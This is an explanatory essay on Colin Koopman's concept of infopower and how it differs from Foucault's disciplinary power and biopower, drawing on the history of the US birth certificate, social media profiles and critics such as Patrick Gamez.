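# Colin Koopman's concept of infopower and its relation to Foucault's disciplinary power and biopower

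## Foucault's kinds of power and Koopman's use of his method

Infopower is the philosopher Colin Koopman's name for a kind of power that fastens people to their data by formatting information about them. Koopman teaches at the University of Oregon and works on the politics of technology and on genealogy, the historical method that Michel Foucault made famous. He worked toward the concept in essays from 2013 and 2014, defined it in the 2018 article *Infopolitics, Biopolitics, Anatomopolitics*, and wrote its history in the book *How We Became Our Data* (2019).

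Koopman's term "infopower" echoes Foucault's "biopower". Foucault (1926–1984) was a French philosopher whose books and lectures of the 1970s describe ways of governing people that involve more than laws and punishments. Koopman wants to add infopower to them, and he explained why in *The Age of ‘Infopolitics’*, a newspaper essay from January 2014. Everyone can say what is wrong when a government takes away freedom of assembly, but people who are uneasy about mass data collection struggle to say exactly what is wrong with it. He thought they lacked the concepts to do so.

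### Three questions about power

Koopman compares kinds of power by asking what techniques each uses (its devices, procedures and documents), what operation it performs on people's conduct, and who its subjects, or targets, are. The third question is harder than it looks, because the same person can be a target as a legal citizen, as a body, or as one living member of a population.

Koopman needs all three parts because a technique alone does not identify a power. Foucault made this point about punishment in his 1973 lectures, and Koopman borrows his example. An execution may repay a debt in one penal system and put a symbolic mark on a body in another. The parts can be separated only in analysis, because every technique does something and every operation requires some technique. Subjects change too. Engineers built cars to move people about, and the people who used them came to think of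 themselves as drivers, who then helped decide what cars were for.

For the three kinds of power that he takes from Foucault, Koopman's answers run as follows.

| Kind of power | Techniques | Operation | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign power | Violence, law, command | Forbidding and permitting | Legal citizens and enslaved subjects |
| Disciplinary power | Surveillance, examination, drilling | Normalizing | Individual bodies |
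| Biopower | Demographics, statistics, security | Regulating | Living populations |

The grid is Koopman's and not Foucault's, and Koopman concedes that it deals in abstract types. Foucault's own accounts are full of particular cases.

### Sovereign power, discipline and biopower

In the first volume of *The History of Sexuality* (1976), Foucault starts from the ruler's right to decide life and death. He traces it to the Roman father, who could dispose of the lives of his children and slaves. Early modern theorists narrowed the right to cases where the sovereign's own existence was in danger. He could send his subjects to war against a foreign enemy and put to death any subject who rose against him. Executing a rebel is the plainest example of this sovereign power. Foucault calls the right lopsided because the sovereign had power over life only through his choice to kill or not to kill. Foucault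 also connects it with a wider practice of taking taxes, goods, labour and blood from subjects.

Disciplinary power acts on people whether or not they have broken a law. Foucault opens the chapter on "docile bodies" in *Discipline and Punish* (1975) with the example of the soldier. In the early seventeenth century, a recruiter looked for a man whose body already suited him to soldiering, with an erect head, broad shoulders and a small belly. By the late eighteenth century, the army could turn a peasant into a soldier. A French ordinance of 20 March 1764 had recruits stand against a wall so that their heels, thighs, waist and shoulders touched it. They learned to look straight at the people they passed, and to keep their head, hands and feet still until ordered to move.

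Foucault finds the detail of this control new. The instructor works on single gestures and supervises the movement as it happens instead of judging the result. The drill also makes the recruit more useful and more obedient at the same time, which Foucault takes to be the defining achievement of discipline. The drill sergeant gets at least as much use out of the recruit's body as a slave-owner gets out of a slave's, without the expense and violence of owning it.

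Besides drill, discipline as Foucault describes it needs examinations and a mechanism that "coerces by means of observation". In the French Christian Schools, which Foucault discusses, no child could enter a lesson beyond his ability, regulations fixed how long each stage lasted, and a pupil who had not learned his catechism might have to hear it on his knees. Foucault used a town under plague to illustrate discipline as a whole. Whereas medieval communities had cast lepers out, the plague town kept its inhabitants in, gave each a place, and regulated the smallest details of daily life. Koopman sums discipline up as coaxing bodies towards a norm without physically coercing them. That is milder than Foucault's phrase "uninterrupted, constant coercion", though by coercion Foucault mostly means the pressure of supervision.

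In his 1976 lectures, *Society Must Be Defended*, Foucault distinguished biopower from discipline by contrasting a technology of security, centred on life, with a technology of drill, centred on the body. Bernard Harcourt (2015), in *Introducing “Society Must Be Defended”*, quotes Foucault's formulas from that year, in which the sovereign could cause death or let live, whereas biopolitics aims to make live and let die.

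In *Michel Foucault's Critical Empiricism Today*, the second of his 2014 essays, Koopman points out that the idea of "making live" is almost unthinkable when applied to one person. No government could direct a single individual to live longer or fall ill less often without an intolerable degree of control. The idea is easy to imagine for a population, and most people approve of it, as they approve of inoculation campaigns and nutritional labels. Foucault explains the reason in his 1976 lectures in terms of chance. Births, illnesses and deaths are unpredictable individually, but across a large number of people they have probabilities that an administration can try to shift. He therefore describes biopolitics as an attempt to control "the series of random events that can occur in a living mass".

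Koopman argues that until somebody has a working technique for counting people, there is no population in any useful sense for a government to act on. Foucault dates the beginnings of demography to the eighteenth century, when writers such as Quesnay, Moheau and Süssmilch studied how resources related to the number of inhabitants. Koopman adds an episode from late 1792, when a committee of the French National Convention told its agents to obtain an exact count of the population, arguing that public prosperity depended on knowing it. The agents found this enormously difficult.

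Discipline and biopower often occur together, and Koopman uses the school lunch to distinguish them. Training a child to eat vegetables is discipline. Tracking how eating vegetables correlates with health among all of a country's schoolchildren is biopower, an idea that skill at training children would never give anyone. Public health often pursues a biopolitical aim by disciplinary means, such as telling people to wash their hands. Other cases of biopower involve hardly any discipline, such as the water systems of cities in rich countries.

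States continued to kill. Foucault observes that wars have been bloodier since the nineteenth century than ever before, but that governments now wage them in the name of the survival of whole populations rather than a threatened king. Executions became rarer, and their defenders spoke less of the enormity of the crime and more of the criminal as a danger to society. According to Harcourt, the analysis in the lectures leads to what Foucault calls "State racism", with colonization and Nazism among the cases. The older power therefore persists inside the newer one, and the rows of Koopman's table do not represent successive periods.

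### The norm

A law divides the obedient from the disobedient, whereas a norm ranks people by how close they come to a standard of what is normal. Foucault argues that norms became more important as power took charge of life. In his account law persists, but courts increasingly work alongside medical and administrative bodies whose function is regulation, and the law itself comes to operate more like a norm.

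In the last lecture of his 1976 course, on 17 March, Foucault said that the norm circulates between discipline and biopower because it applies equally well to a body and to a population. There is a normal way for a recruit to hold his head and a normal death rate for a town, and officials can measure deviation from either. Foucault's main example was sex, which he placed at the pivot between the body and the population because it concerned both the training of individual bodies and, through births, the size and health of the population.

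Discipline and biopolitics use norms somewhat differently. In lectures of 1978, Foucault said that discipline starts from a norm and then sorts the normal from the abnormal. For example, a recruit must stand flat against a wall, and either does or does not. Biopolitics starts from how some feature is distributed, such as mortality by district, and takes its norm from the more favourable distributions. Lemm and Vatter (2017) write that discipline measures bodies against an external standard, while biopolitics borrows from biology the idea that organisms regulate themselves and can create new norms when the old ones would keep them ill.

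I would not draw the line too sharply, one is tempted to say on Foucault's behalf, because his own school example blurs it.

Foucault writes that punishments in the Christian Schools upheld an order of a "mixed nature". Regulations laid down this order, but it was also based on observable regularities, such as the time pupils took to perform an exercise. Some of discipline's norms, too, came from observed facts.

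Koopman applies to discipline a remark from Foucault's 1978 lecture that the normal comes first and the norm follows from it. In the lecture, that remark describes biopolitics, and Koopman has just quoted Foucault as saying that discipline starts from a norm. By 1978 Foucault was also calling the work of discipline "normation" and reserving "normalization" for biopolitics, but Koopman, for clarity, keeps using "normalization" for discipline, including in his table. Neither point undermines his main claim that disciplinary power and biopower are both powers of the norm.

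### Two meanings of "biopower"

The term "biopower" is more confusing. Foucault describes a power over life with two poles, an "anatomo-politics of the human body" (discipline) and a "bio-politics of the population", and he calls the era of both the era of "bio-power". In this usage, discipline is part of biopower. In *The Government of Living Beings*, Lemke also reads Foucault as distinguishing two basic forms of a single power over life.

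Koopman uses "biopower" only for the population pole. In a note, he acknowledges that Foucault used the wider sense, which includes discipline, on "at least one occasion", and calls that choice of words regrettable because another term could have covered the combination. "At least one occasion" understates Foucault's use, since he relies on the wider sense for several pages of *The History of Sexuality*. In Koopman's terminology, a word ending in "-power" names a way of exercising power, and the matching word in "-politics" names the political order that this exercise produces. Biopower therefore goes with biopolitics, and infopower with infopolitics. Because Koopman uses "biopower" in the narrow sense, his claim that infopower is not reducible to biopower does not cover discipline, and he has to argue that case separately.

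### Genealogy, and the difference between method and concepts

Foucault arrived at these kinds of power by genealogy, which he called a "history of the present". Koopman describes it as an inquiry into the complexity and contingency of the conditions of the present. For example, Foucault traced sexuality, which many people take for a deep and natural fact about themselves, to a tangle of practices that included religious confession, psychiatric examinations, family surveillance and public health campaigns. These practices did not have to combine as they did, but the result now limits what people can do and be. The idea of studying conditions comes from Immanuel Kant, who looked for the conditions that make experience possible at all times. Foucault studied conditions that arose at particular points in history.

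A genealogist also cares less about origins than about emergence. Koopman explains that, for identity papers, the moment that matters is when officials began to expect them from nearly everybody, rather than when the first one was issued.

In *Putting Foucault to Work*, Koopman and the anthropologist Tomas Matza (2013) argue that working in this way means taking on less of Foucault than people often suppose. They separate Foucault's "analytics", or methods, from his concepts. Genealogy is a method, while discipline and biopower are concepts he reached by using that method on particular material. Scholars can use either without the other. For example, a historian could write a genealogy of sovereign power, and plenty of authors write about biopower without doing any genealogy.

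Koopman and Matza think that carelessly applying Foucault's concepts in new settings distorts both the concepts and the new evidence, which is made to fit a framework he built for something else. Their example is "governmentality", Foucault's term for the rationalities by which authorities govern conduct. He developed it within a history of liberalism, and anthropologists have since applied it in places with a very different relation to liberalism. Koopman and Matza say such work can succeed, but only if the researcher detaches the concept from its original setting. They can cite Foucault in support, since he denied that he was constructing a theory of power and described power and knowledge as an "analytical grid".

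Behind this is a dispute over how to understand biopower after Foucault. The Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben holds that Western politics was biopolitics from its origin, and he treats the death camp as its model. Koopman objects that a concept applied to the whole of Western history no longer distinguishes anything. He prefers the work of the philosopher Ian Hacking, who studied the "avalanche of numbers" in the nineteenth century, when states began to collect statistics on health, crime and education. Hacking showed that counting people required categories that then changed how people thought of themselves. Koopman grants Agamben that one can conceive of a politics of life without statistics, and that Foucault's published books mention statistics only in passing. But he denies that anyone could write the actual history of modern biopower without including them.

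Foucault fitted his concepts to institutions of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, so a genealogist of credit scores or social media profiles should not assume in advance either that those concepts apply or that they fail. The distinction between Foucault's method and his concepts therefore lets Koopman look for a new kind of power, infopower, but does not show that one exists. Koopman said in 2014 that a complete argument would take a book.

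Koopman's three questions do not fit neatly into this scheme. He drew them from Foucault's accounts of discipline and biopower, so they are not quite pure method, and almost anything can be described neatly under the headings of technique, operation and subject. Koopman and Matza note the general difficulty in a footnote, where they consider how a concept such as discipline can become a fixed lens through which the inquirer sees everything else. Koopman responds that political concepts have to come from patient empirical work, so each row in the table is only as sound as the historical research behind it.

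## What infopower is and why it works through formats

Koopman's table of kinds of power lists the format as infopower's technique, fastening as its operation, and the informational person as its subject. People who design a form or a database decide what shape information about others must take. The format then fastens those others in two senses, by tying them to the information and by making them quicker to deal with.

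A format is the preset structure that data must fit to count as data. In *The Political Theory of Data*, Koopman (2021) uses the word for whatever structures data so that someone can record, store, process and retrieve them, which includes far more than file types such as PDF. A format is partly technical (how many letters fit in a box) and partly conceptual (which answers the box allows). His usual example is a drop-down list labelled "Gender" on a website's registration page. Whoever designed the list decided that gender was worth recording, that each user has exactly one, and which genders a user can have. If a user's gender is missing from the list, the website cannot store it.

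Koopman explains the point using the work of Claude Shannon, the Bell Labs engineer whose 1948 paper *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* founded information theory. Shannon measured information by the amount of choice among possible messages. If all the options are equally likely, a choice between two carries one bit of information, a choice among thirty carries about 4.9 bits (log₂ 30), and a list with a single option carries none. The designer of a list therefore decides, before anyone uses it, the most that a user can tell the website. Koopman concludes that there is no raw data, only data with more or less structure.

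Koopman uses "fastening" to mean both tying down and speeding up. An email address ties its owner into a network of people who expect replies and lets the owner reply much faster. He thinks the tying makes the speed possible. Once a person has ticked a racial category on a census form, agencies can load the answer into one database after another and quickly produce analyses of the neighbourhood. Koopman counts both examples as fastening, although the email user acts faster, whereas the person on the census form does nothing more and other people handle the data faster. The word also occurs in the English translation of Foucault's lectures on psychiatric power, but Koopman points out that the French verb there, *s'ajuster*, is closer to "adjust".

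An informational person is someone partly made up of data. Koopman (2019), in *Information before information theory*, denies that data merely represent people who would be complete without them. John Cheney-Lippold's book *We Are Data* treats data identities as layers on top of a self, but Koopman considers them true aspects of the self. In *How We Became Our Data*, he says more modestly that people are their numbers, though not only their numbers. He observes that hardly anyone could refuse to give a Social Security number to a banker considering their mortgage application.

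This kind of dependence does not prove the claim, because people also depend on their house keys. The claim is most convincing for statuses such as citizen, heir or adult, which a person can exercise only with the right records. It is less obvious for someone's private sense of who they are. For that, Koopman borrows Hacking's idea of a "looping effect", in which people change in response to how they are labelled, as when a psychologist labels them anxious.

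Registering and processing information both depend on formatting. A clerk needs a form or a ledger column to register a birth, and nobody can count or sort births until they are registered. Koopman cites the computer scientist Niklaus Wirth, who titled his 1976 textbook *Algorithms + Data Structures = Programs*. In this equation, formats are the data structures, and algorithms do the processing. Wirth pointed out that the right method for sorting numbers depends on whether they are stored in sequential files on a disk or in a computer's working memory. Processing also influences formatting, since designers usually choose a format with some later use in mind.

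### The birth certificate, 1903 to 1933

The standard US birth certificate is Koopman's main example. According to *Birth Certificate Standardization*, a page from the University of Oregon project Our Data Ourselves, a chief statistician at the Census Bureau recalled that in 1900 no two states used exactly the same birth and death certificates. Health departments and churches recorded births in index books, which held a great deal of information but were hard to search.

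In 1903 the Census Bureau and the American Public Health Association published a standard certificate. "Every detail called for by the standard certificate has a specific use," they wrote. The sheet was to measure 6 by 8 inches, including an inch for binding, so that clerks could tell it at once from a death certificate. The Bureau calculated that the sheets would fit in drawers 8¼ inches wide, that 500 would make a volume about 2 inches thick, and that 80,000 would need shelf space of 3 by 5 feet. Each state was to have a registrar who divided it into districts, appointed a local registrar for each, and collected the original certificates every month.

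The Census Bureau soon set a target of registering at least 90 percent of births in every state. At first no state could show that it had reached the target, because nobody had a reliable count of births to compare with the registers. The Children's Bureau, a federal agency under Julia Lathrop, began to solve this problem in 1913. Its volunteers, all women, went from house to house in selected neighbourhoods and recorded the babies they found, so that officials could check the registers against these records. The Census Bureau took over these audits in 1917 and used them to decide which states to admit to its "Birth Registration Area". By 1933 every state had passed.

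The Children's Bureau's *An Outline for a Birth-Registration Test* (1919) is a manual for groups that wanted to carry out such an audit. It opens: "Who are you? What is your name? How old are you?" The Bureau says that anyone can answer, but some people will find it hard to prove their answers, as many young men had just discovered when the army drafted them. A birth record would show that a person was old enough to start or leave school, work, vote or marry. It would also help with life insurance, an inheritance or a passport.

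Jeremy Bentham had asked nearly the same question in the late eighteenth century. He thought ordinary names were too irregular to identify people, so he proposed giving everyone in a nation a unique name and tattooing it on their wrist, as English sailors did with their own names. Nobody tried this, but the American campaign led officials to expect an answer on paper from nearly everyone.

The manual is good evidence that fastening ties people down, since the Bureau wanted one document to follow a person from school to the inheritance of property. It is also some evidence that fastening speeds things up, because the Bureau promised that registered people could "easily" establish who they were. Koopman's better evidence for speed is the Social Security system, which enrolled 90 percent of eligible workers in a few months in the winter of 1936–37. States had taken thirty years to register 90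 percent of births, though Social Security could build on their methods.

The people who wrote the manual thought a birth record should be one of a child's "inalienable rights", and they worried about children who lacked one. Among the babies volunteers examined in one southern county, 76.8 percent of the white babies had a record, compared with 38.4 percent of the Black babies. Koopman can accept all this. He does not regard formatting as bad in itself, and he argues that lacking documents became such a serious disadvantage only because officials had come to expect them of everyone. Infopower therefore affects the people a format leaves out as well as those it records.

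### What the form settles in advance

In the summer of 2017, a Los Angeles woman gave birth to her daughter, Jemma Cook, in the family car before they could reach a hospital. California hospitals have to help register only the babies born on their premises, so her parents waited more than a month for an appointment with the county health department to register her. They had to bring five kinds of proof, including proof that Jemma had been born alive, which they could provide by bringing her along. Her birth certificate gives her place of birth as "Automobile". Koopman remarks in *How We Became Our Data* that an automobile is not much of a place, but the form required an entry for place of birth.

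The name field has had larger effects. A birth certificate gives a child a single name in two or three parts, which only a legal procedure can change. Many people once had no such fixed name. Around 1842 an official found at least 25 men called George Cowie in the small Scottish town of Buckie, and in 1908 the mayor of Metz complained that brothers often had different surnames. In 1902 the US government began a project to standardize Native American names, which had failed by 1913. Over the next two decades, other agencies largely standardized the general population's names without intending to, because people needed a fixed name to take part in their programmes.

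Koopman writes, "Before I take any action in my name, I take my name." By then, someone else has formatted it. He does not think that every restriction on names is a harm, but many registration systems still have trouble with people who have no surname, two surnames in no fixed order, or a name that varies depending on whom they are with. Women also spend far more hours than men changing their names in official records after a marriage or divorce.

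The field for sex, which Koopman usually calls "gender", works similarly but has fewer options. For most of the past century, the form required one entry from a short list, and adults chose it before the child could have a view. People distinguished boys from girls before birth certificates existed, but the form made the answer compulsory and gave other offices a record to copy. The card that the Children's Bureau designed for its volunteers had no box for sex, presumably because they could check whether a birth was on record without it. It did have boxes for each parent's race, with the instruction "White or colored".

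Early birth certificates also recorded the parents' race, and a historian's work outside Koopman's project supports his argument here. According to *Birth Registration and the Administration of White Supremacy*, white Americans before the twentieth century mostly thought they could tell a person's race by looking, and officials rarely documented it. Birth records gave states a written race for each person and a way to trace ancestry. Segregationists could use both to reclassify American Indians as Black.

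### The Facebook profile and the homepage

If all data have a format and every format involves infopower, the concept explains very little. Koopman addressed this problem in a symposium on his book at Syndicate, a website for discussions of academic books, when he replied to the political theorist Jennifer Forestal. He compared a Facebook profile with the personal homepages of the earlier web. Both have formats, but Facebook asks its users to describe themselves in familiar categories such as gender and sexuality, whereas someone building a homepage need not even consider them. He added that this does not make Facebook "bad".

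The profile fastens people in both senses, constraining what they do and speeding it up. Users choose their favourite books and films from a database of other people's favourites, and they can publicly list as friends only people who also have profiles. They can also keep in touch with distant relatives very quickly, and phone notifications prompt them to do so more often.

By this test, a format carries power when it makes people specify who they are in terms somebody else has chosen. This restriction is sensible, but Koopman does not always keep to it. In *Information before information theory*, he says that no bit of information has a politically innocent format. Two years later, in *The Political Theory of Data*, he grants that some categories are innocent and says that formats become unavoidably political when they structure data about people. The later version is easier to defend, though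 the distinction it draws is a matter of degree, because a homepage with a standard "About me" section is already partly a profile.

### Why Koopman starts from formats and not from communication

Before anyone can communicate a piece of information, someone has to give it a form, and Koopman thinks this step can have political effects of its own. In his view, scholars of new media often start too late, by asking what a technology does to communication, such as whether it helps citizens debate or spreads falsehoods.

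Shannon's theory begins after that step. He defined the fundamental problem of communication as reproducing at one point a message selected at another, and he assumed a set of possible messages from which the sender selects. His theory covers how to encode and transmit the selection, but not how the set came to contain those messages and no others. Koopman criticizes the historians who date the information society from 1948, when clerks had already been filling in standard forms for decades. He does not blame Shannon for leaving the question out, since Shannon said repeatedly that he was working on communication.

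On Koopman's reading, Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher of deliberative democracy, also takes formatted information as given. Habermas holds that a norm is valid if everyone it might affect could agree to it in rational discourse. This discourse requires conditions that allow the "free processing" of information and reasons, but Habermas does not explain how information is put into a form people can process. His followers can criticize a format that distorts discussion, such as a complaints form with no room for the most common complaint. Koopman argues that they cannot criticize a format that does some other kind of harm while the information circulates freely. Worse, they would have to welcome it, because their theory commits them to promoting the free circulation of information.

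Corey McCall, another contributor to Syndicate, highlights Koopman's example of identity theft. When a thief borrows money with someone else's Social Security number, the victim is harmed because the lender receives the number accurately and acts on it, not because the thief obstructs the flow of information.

The argument is less effective against Habermas than Koopman suggests. A rule that every birth certificate must record one of two sexes is a norm, so the people it affects can ask whether they could all agree to it, even if it never distorts a conversation. Koopman treats information as the material of discourse and overlooks that it can also be the topic. But he does show that Habermas gives readers no particular reason to examine formats, and that people who deliberate rely on categories others have already drawn up.

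Koopman himself considers a different objection, that data are communicable by nature. On this view, any data that one machine can read could also pass to another, so a theory of communication would cover everything that matters about information. He replies that an abacus stores a number but cannot send it anywhere. Making a device communicate takes further work, so data can exist before communication. If an abacus communicated with anyone who looked at it, he adds, then every physical object would communicate and the word would mean nothing.

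This reply only partly succeeds. The abacus shows that a device can hold data without being able to transmit them. But the objection was about whether data are communicable, and anyone who knows how an abacus works can read the number and pass it on. An abacus also isn't like every other physical object, because its beads stand for units and tens by a shared convention.

Koopman could have granted that all data are communicable without losing his main point. A birth certificate that nobody read would have little effect on anyone, so its effects depend on communication. But when the form lacks the right option, the form is at fault, and officials could not fix it by sharing the certificate more efficiently.

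### Formats or algorithms

Most research on the politics of data concerns algorithms, the step-by-step procedures by which computers process information. Koopman once put them first too, calling the algorithm the exemplary technology of infopolitics in a conference draft, *Infopolitics* (Koopman, 2015). By 2021 he had two arguments for studying formats. First, algorithms cannot run without formats, so if algorithms are political, formats share in their politics. Second, formats have a politics of their own, much as guns do. A gun is very effective for killing and nearly useless for anything else, and a two-option gender list is similarly good for sorting people into two genders and little else.

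Neither argument shows that formats matter more than algorithms. Wirth described the two as "inseparably intertwined", and a chapter title in Koopman's later book *Data Equals* (2025) puts a plus sign between formats and algorithms.

Koopman prefers formats as a target of reform because people who are not developers can say how a format should change, as he told Forestal in the Syndicate exchange. Anyone who sees a gender list on a registration page can propose adding an option or dropping the question, but few people could say which line of a ranking algorithm to rewrite. This is a good reason, though it also counts in favour of Habermas, because people who discuss how a form should change are deliberating.

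Koopman admits that he has shown only that change is possible, and his account of names suggests why it may be slow. Formats seldom work alone, and a name field connects a person's entry in one database to many other records. An office can quickly redesign its form to accept two surnames in either order, but it will still have to exchange records with offices that accept only one.

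## Whether infopower differs from discipline and biopower

Koopman claims that infopower cannot be reduced to discipline or biopower. He means that a full account of how institutions train bodies and manage populations would still leave out something that formats do. He accepts that the three often work together.

In 2014, Koopman had made a weaker claim. He described an infopower at work "within and alongside of biopower" and left open whether it had since become a power in its own right. Some of his best examples of something new came from finance, where banks turned risky mortgages into securities and traders moved from the pit floor to the screen. These changes seemed to him to have little to do with managing populations. By 2018, he had decided that infopower was a separate power, and he compared it with the other three. The second column below adds a contrast he draws in his text.

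| Kind of power | Governs by | Techniques | Operation | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infopower | Format | Formats and forms | Fastening | Informational persons |
| Biopower | Norm | Demographics, statistics, security | Regulating | Living populations |
| Disciplinary power | Norm | Surveillance, examination, drilling | Normalizing | Individual bodies |
| Sovereign power | Law | Violence, law, command | Forbidding and permitting | Legal citizens and enslaved subjects |

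### The argument

Koopman starts with three questions about a form of power, concerning its technique, its operation and its subject. Two forms of power can be alike in one of these respects and still be distinct, as when a school and a census office both keep files.

Koopman's next premise is that discipline and biopower both work through norms. Foucault had separated the norm from the law, and Koopman wants to separate the format from both. The German media theorist Friedrich Kittler had already distinguished "an empire of standards" from norms and laws. Koopman prefers "format" to "standard" because it sounds less official and more flexible, which suits the templates of social media companies.

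Koopman's argument depends on whether formats have effects that norms do not explain. His main example is the demand for a standardized name, and he also cites social media profiles, which restrict how users present themselves. He says that discipline and biopower are "insufficient" to explain such cases, but in the article he asserts this more than he argues for it.

The missing argument might be that discipline corrects people, whereas a clerk applying a format corrects only the entry. A sergeant makes a slouching recruit stand up straight, but a clerk who finds that a name does not fit the form sends it back or writes something else in the box, without training anyone. In *How We Became Our Data*, Koopman says that whoever does not fit a format can try again or go their own way. Biopower would not explain the standard name either, since a statistician could count each baby once by using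 a number.

A form with twenty boxes for a surname will cut short a name of thirty letters, even though nobody thinks such a name is a defect in its owner. A critic could answer that a standard name is just a norm for names. That is partly right, and it is even more plausible for the sex field, where the permitted answers came from ideas about which bodies are normal. But Koopman needs only some cases like the surname, because he never says that formats work without norms.

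His last premise is that, between about 1913 and 1938, information in the United States became a general apparatus, and later a universal one in which everyone could expect to take part. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, officials and employers had used worker record books, statistical manuals and biographical files in the service of discipline or biopower. Koopman illustrates the difference with Bentham, who intended his panopticon, a prison designed for constant observation, mainly for prisoners, but his identifying tattoo for the whole nation.

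The evidence for this premise comes from several fields besides birth registration, two of which Leonard D'Cruz (2019) summarizes in *Colin Koopman, How We Became Our Data*. From 1917 to 1937, American psychologists turned personality into a set of measurable traits. In 1936, for example, Gordon Allport and H. S. Odbert published a list of 17,953 English words for traits. In the 1920s and 1930s, the real estate industry put the racial composition of neighbourhoods on its appraisal forms. This made possible "redlining", the refusal of home loans based on the race of a neighbourhood's residents.

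Koopman has a precedent for treating this kind of spread as significant. In his 1975 lectures, Foucault said that the power of normalization had established itself by linking different institutions, without ever relying on just one. Still, a technique can spread widely and keep its old function. The history shows that formatting became general, but Koopman needs the premise about norms to show that formatting was a new kind of power.

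### Layers, and the birth certificate as a test

Koopman describes infopower as a layer added to older forms of power, which remain active. He does not think that an age of infopower followed an age of biopower. Foucault said much the same of his own concepts in 1978, when he denied that there had been a legal age, then a disciplinary age, then an age of security.

Allowing infopower to operate alongside discipline and biopower makes the claim that it is distinct more plausible, but also harder to test. If someone finds biopower at work in a birth certificate, Koopman can agree and say that infopower is there too. A fair test therefore requires looking for something that discipline and biopower don't explain.

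Koopman himself has supplied much of the material for such a test. In *Standard Forms of Power*, Koopman, Sheehey and colleagues (2018) study the American birth certificate as a point where biopower and sovereign power meet. They quote a 1908 Census Bureau pamphlet that gives three reasons for registering births and deaths, in increasing order of importance: knowledge of the movement of population, protection of health, and protection of legal rights. They assign the first two to biopower and the third to sovereign power, because a birth record helped settle who could lawfully claim a title, a property or an inheritance.

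They call the certificate an "exchanger", a term they take from Foucault. An exchanger connects two practices that remain different, makes both more durable, and changes them. Birth registration made infant mortality statistics reliable, and it made child labour laws seem workable because officials could verify a child's age.

The legal use of birth certificates poses some difficulty for Koopman's case for infopower. Demographers can count births without knowing anyone's name, but a court needs to know that the person in front of it is the one on the certificate. The fixed name, his best example of something that norms do not explain, therefore served a purpose that he and his colleagues attribute to sovereign power. The example is evidence against reducing infopower to discipline or biopower, but it does not yet show that a fourth kind of power is needed.

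The certificate's role as an exchanger also does not settle whether infopower differs from discipline and biopower. Foucault called the family an exchanger between an older system of kinship and inheritance and the newer one of sexuality, but he did not conclude that families exercise a separate power.

D'Cruz reports that Koopman concedes in the book that the three motives lend themselves to an analysis in terms of biopower or sovereign power. Koopman still insists on a further layer that formatted people and let them take part in a growing network of records. The best argument for that layer is that what officials brought about differed from what they wanted. Heirs had proved their claims by other means for centuries. Once nearly everyone had a certificate, a bank or a passport office could routinely ask for one, and offices unconcerned with public health or inheritance came to use the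 same few data points about a person. Both of the older forms of power helped to produce that result, but neither requires it.

### Files and statistics in Foucault

Koopman collects many passages about information from Foucault's own books and lectures. *Discipline and Punish* describes how examinations produce a mass of documents that "capture and fix" people, and it presents the delinquent as the product of permanent, individualized documentation. In lectures from the same period, Foucault speaks of a "pangraphic panopticism", in which supervisors watch people, write everything down, grade what each person does, and pass the results up a hierarchy. He also discusses the savings books and work record books that employers and officials used in the early nineteenth century to control irregular conduct.

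For biopower, the evidence is statistics. Foucault discusses them most fully in his 1978 lectures, but he did not want those unfinished lectures published.

Koopman replies that Foucault mentions these devices without developing them, and never gathers them into an account of the power of information as such. This is accurate about Foucault but a weak defence of infopower, because a reader could accept it and conclude that somebody should write more about the files of disciplinary power. Foucault's phrase "capture and fix" is already close to half of what Koopman means by "fastening", which is tying people down.

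Koopman's argument is stronger when he asks how many people the files covered and what they were for. Schools, prisons and asylums kept files on the people in their charge to correct or confine them. Daniel Smith, a philosopher who has written on Koopman's book, recalls an entry Foucault found in the archives, the only surviving record of a man's life. It says that Jean Antoine Touzard, an apostate friar and supposed monster, entered the castle of Bicêtre on 21 April 1701. Smith observes that institutions then kept data mainly on people they considered abnormal, whereas today the people in difficulty are those without documents. A record that everyone must have, whether or not anyone wants to correct them, seems to work differently from a file on a prisoner.

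### Whether biopolitics already covers data about individuals

Patrick Gamez (2023) makes the most detailed case against Koopman in *Inhuman Hermeneutics of the Self*, though he accepts nearly all of Koopman's history. He agrees that birth certificates and racial appraisal forms were new technologies, and that kinds of power overlap instead of succeeding one another. He sets discipline aside and argues that the data economy continues biopolitics.

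Gamez objects partly to what he calls an "explosion of powers". Scholars have proposed psycho-power, metric power, datapower, ontopower and many others. Email changed how people communicate and how they deal with authority, but he thinks it would trivialize the subject to call this "mailpower". He argues that a power in Foucault's sense needs its own form of knowledge and of selfhood. He doubts that the informational person is a new kind of self, since every social setting offers people some categories and withholds others.

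Koopman uses email as an example of fastening and would class it under infopower, along with certificates and profiles. His concept is meant to reduce the number of separate powers that such devices might suggest, so the mailpower joke does not quite work as a criticism of it.

Koopman separates infopower from biopower partly because biopower acts on populations and infopower on persons. Gamez's positive argument, which is more serious, is that Foucault's biopolitics was never only about populations. In a 1979 lecture, Foucault said that modern political rationality both individualizes and totalizes. Gamez admits that the lecture does not use the word "biopolitics", but it covers the same material as Foucault's courses on the subject. In those courses, he went on to study liberal government, which leaves people free to pursue their interests and manages the risks that come with freedom, often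 through insurance.

Gamez offers a rival history of personal data, drawing on the historian Dan Bouk's study of how American insurers turned people into bearers of risk. The insurers wavered between "classing", or sorting people into ever finer groups, and "smoothing", or merging them into large groups to find regularities. They began by predicting deaths, then put a money value on lives, and later promoted medical and public health measures to prolong them. Their methods helped prepare the way for Social Security, one of Koopman's own examples. On this account, institutions collected detailed data about individuals because they were managing life and death across a population.

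This weakens the contrast between populations and persons, but it does not show that biopower explains everything formats do, because a risk score and a fixed name have different uses. An insurer needs a name to know whom to pay, but cannot use the name to predict when its owner will die. Koopman could also repeat his complaint about Agamben, that a concept applied too broadly no longer distinguishes anything. Gamez could reply that Foucault himself broadened the concept of biopower.

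Gamez's position also contains a tension. He holds that digital data have changed both what counts as knowledge and what kind of self people have. In his view, knowing oneself now means deferring to algorithms that find patterns nobody can interpret, and the self they reveal consists only of behavior. By his own test, a new form of knowledge joined to a new form of selfhood should count as a new power. He can say that both grew out of biopolitics, but Koopman said the same of infopower in 2014.

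Even so, this would not support Koopman's dates, because Gamez places the break at digital data and machine learning, long after the first standard certificates. He thinks Koopman largely avoids the question of how data changed knowledge. Koopman does write of a "data episteme", a way of reasoning in which information is a sufficient basis for more information. D'Cruz finds this the more controversial part of the book. Foucault used "episteme" for the conditions that determine which statements can be true or false, and held that a culture has only one at a time. Showing that data influence the production of knowledge is far from enough to establish an episteme in this sense.

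### Formats that keep people out

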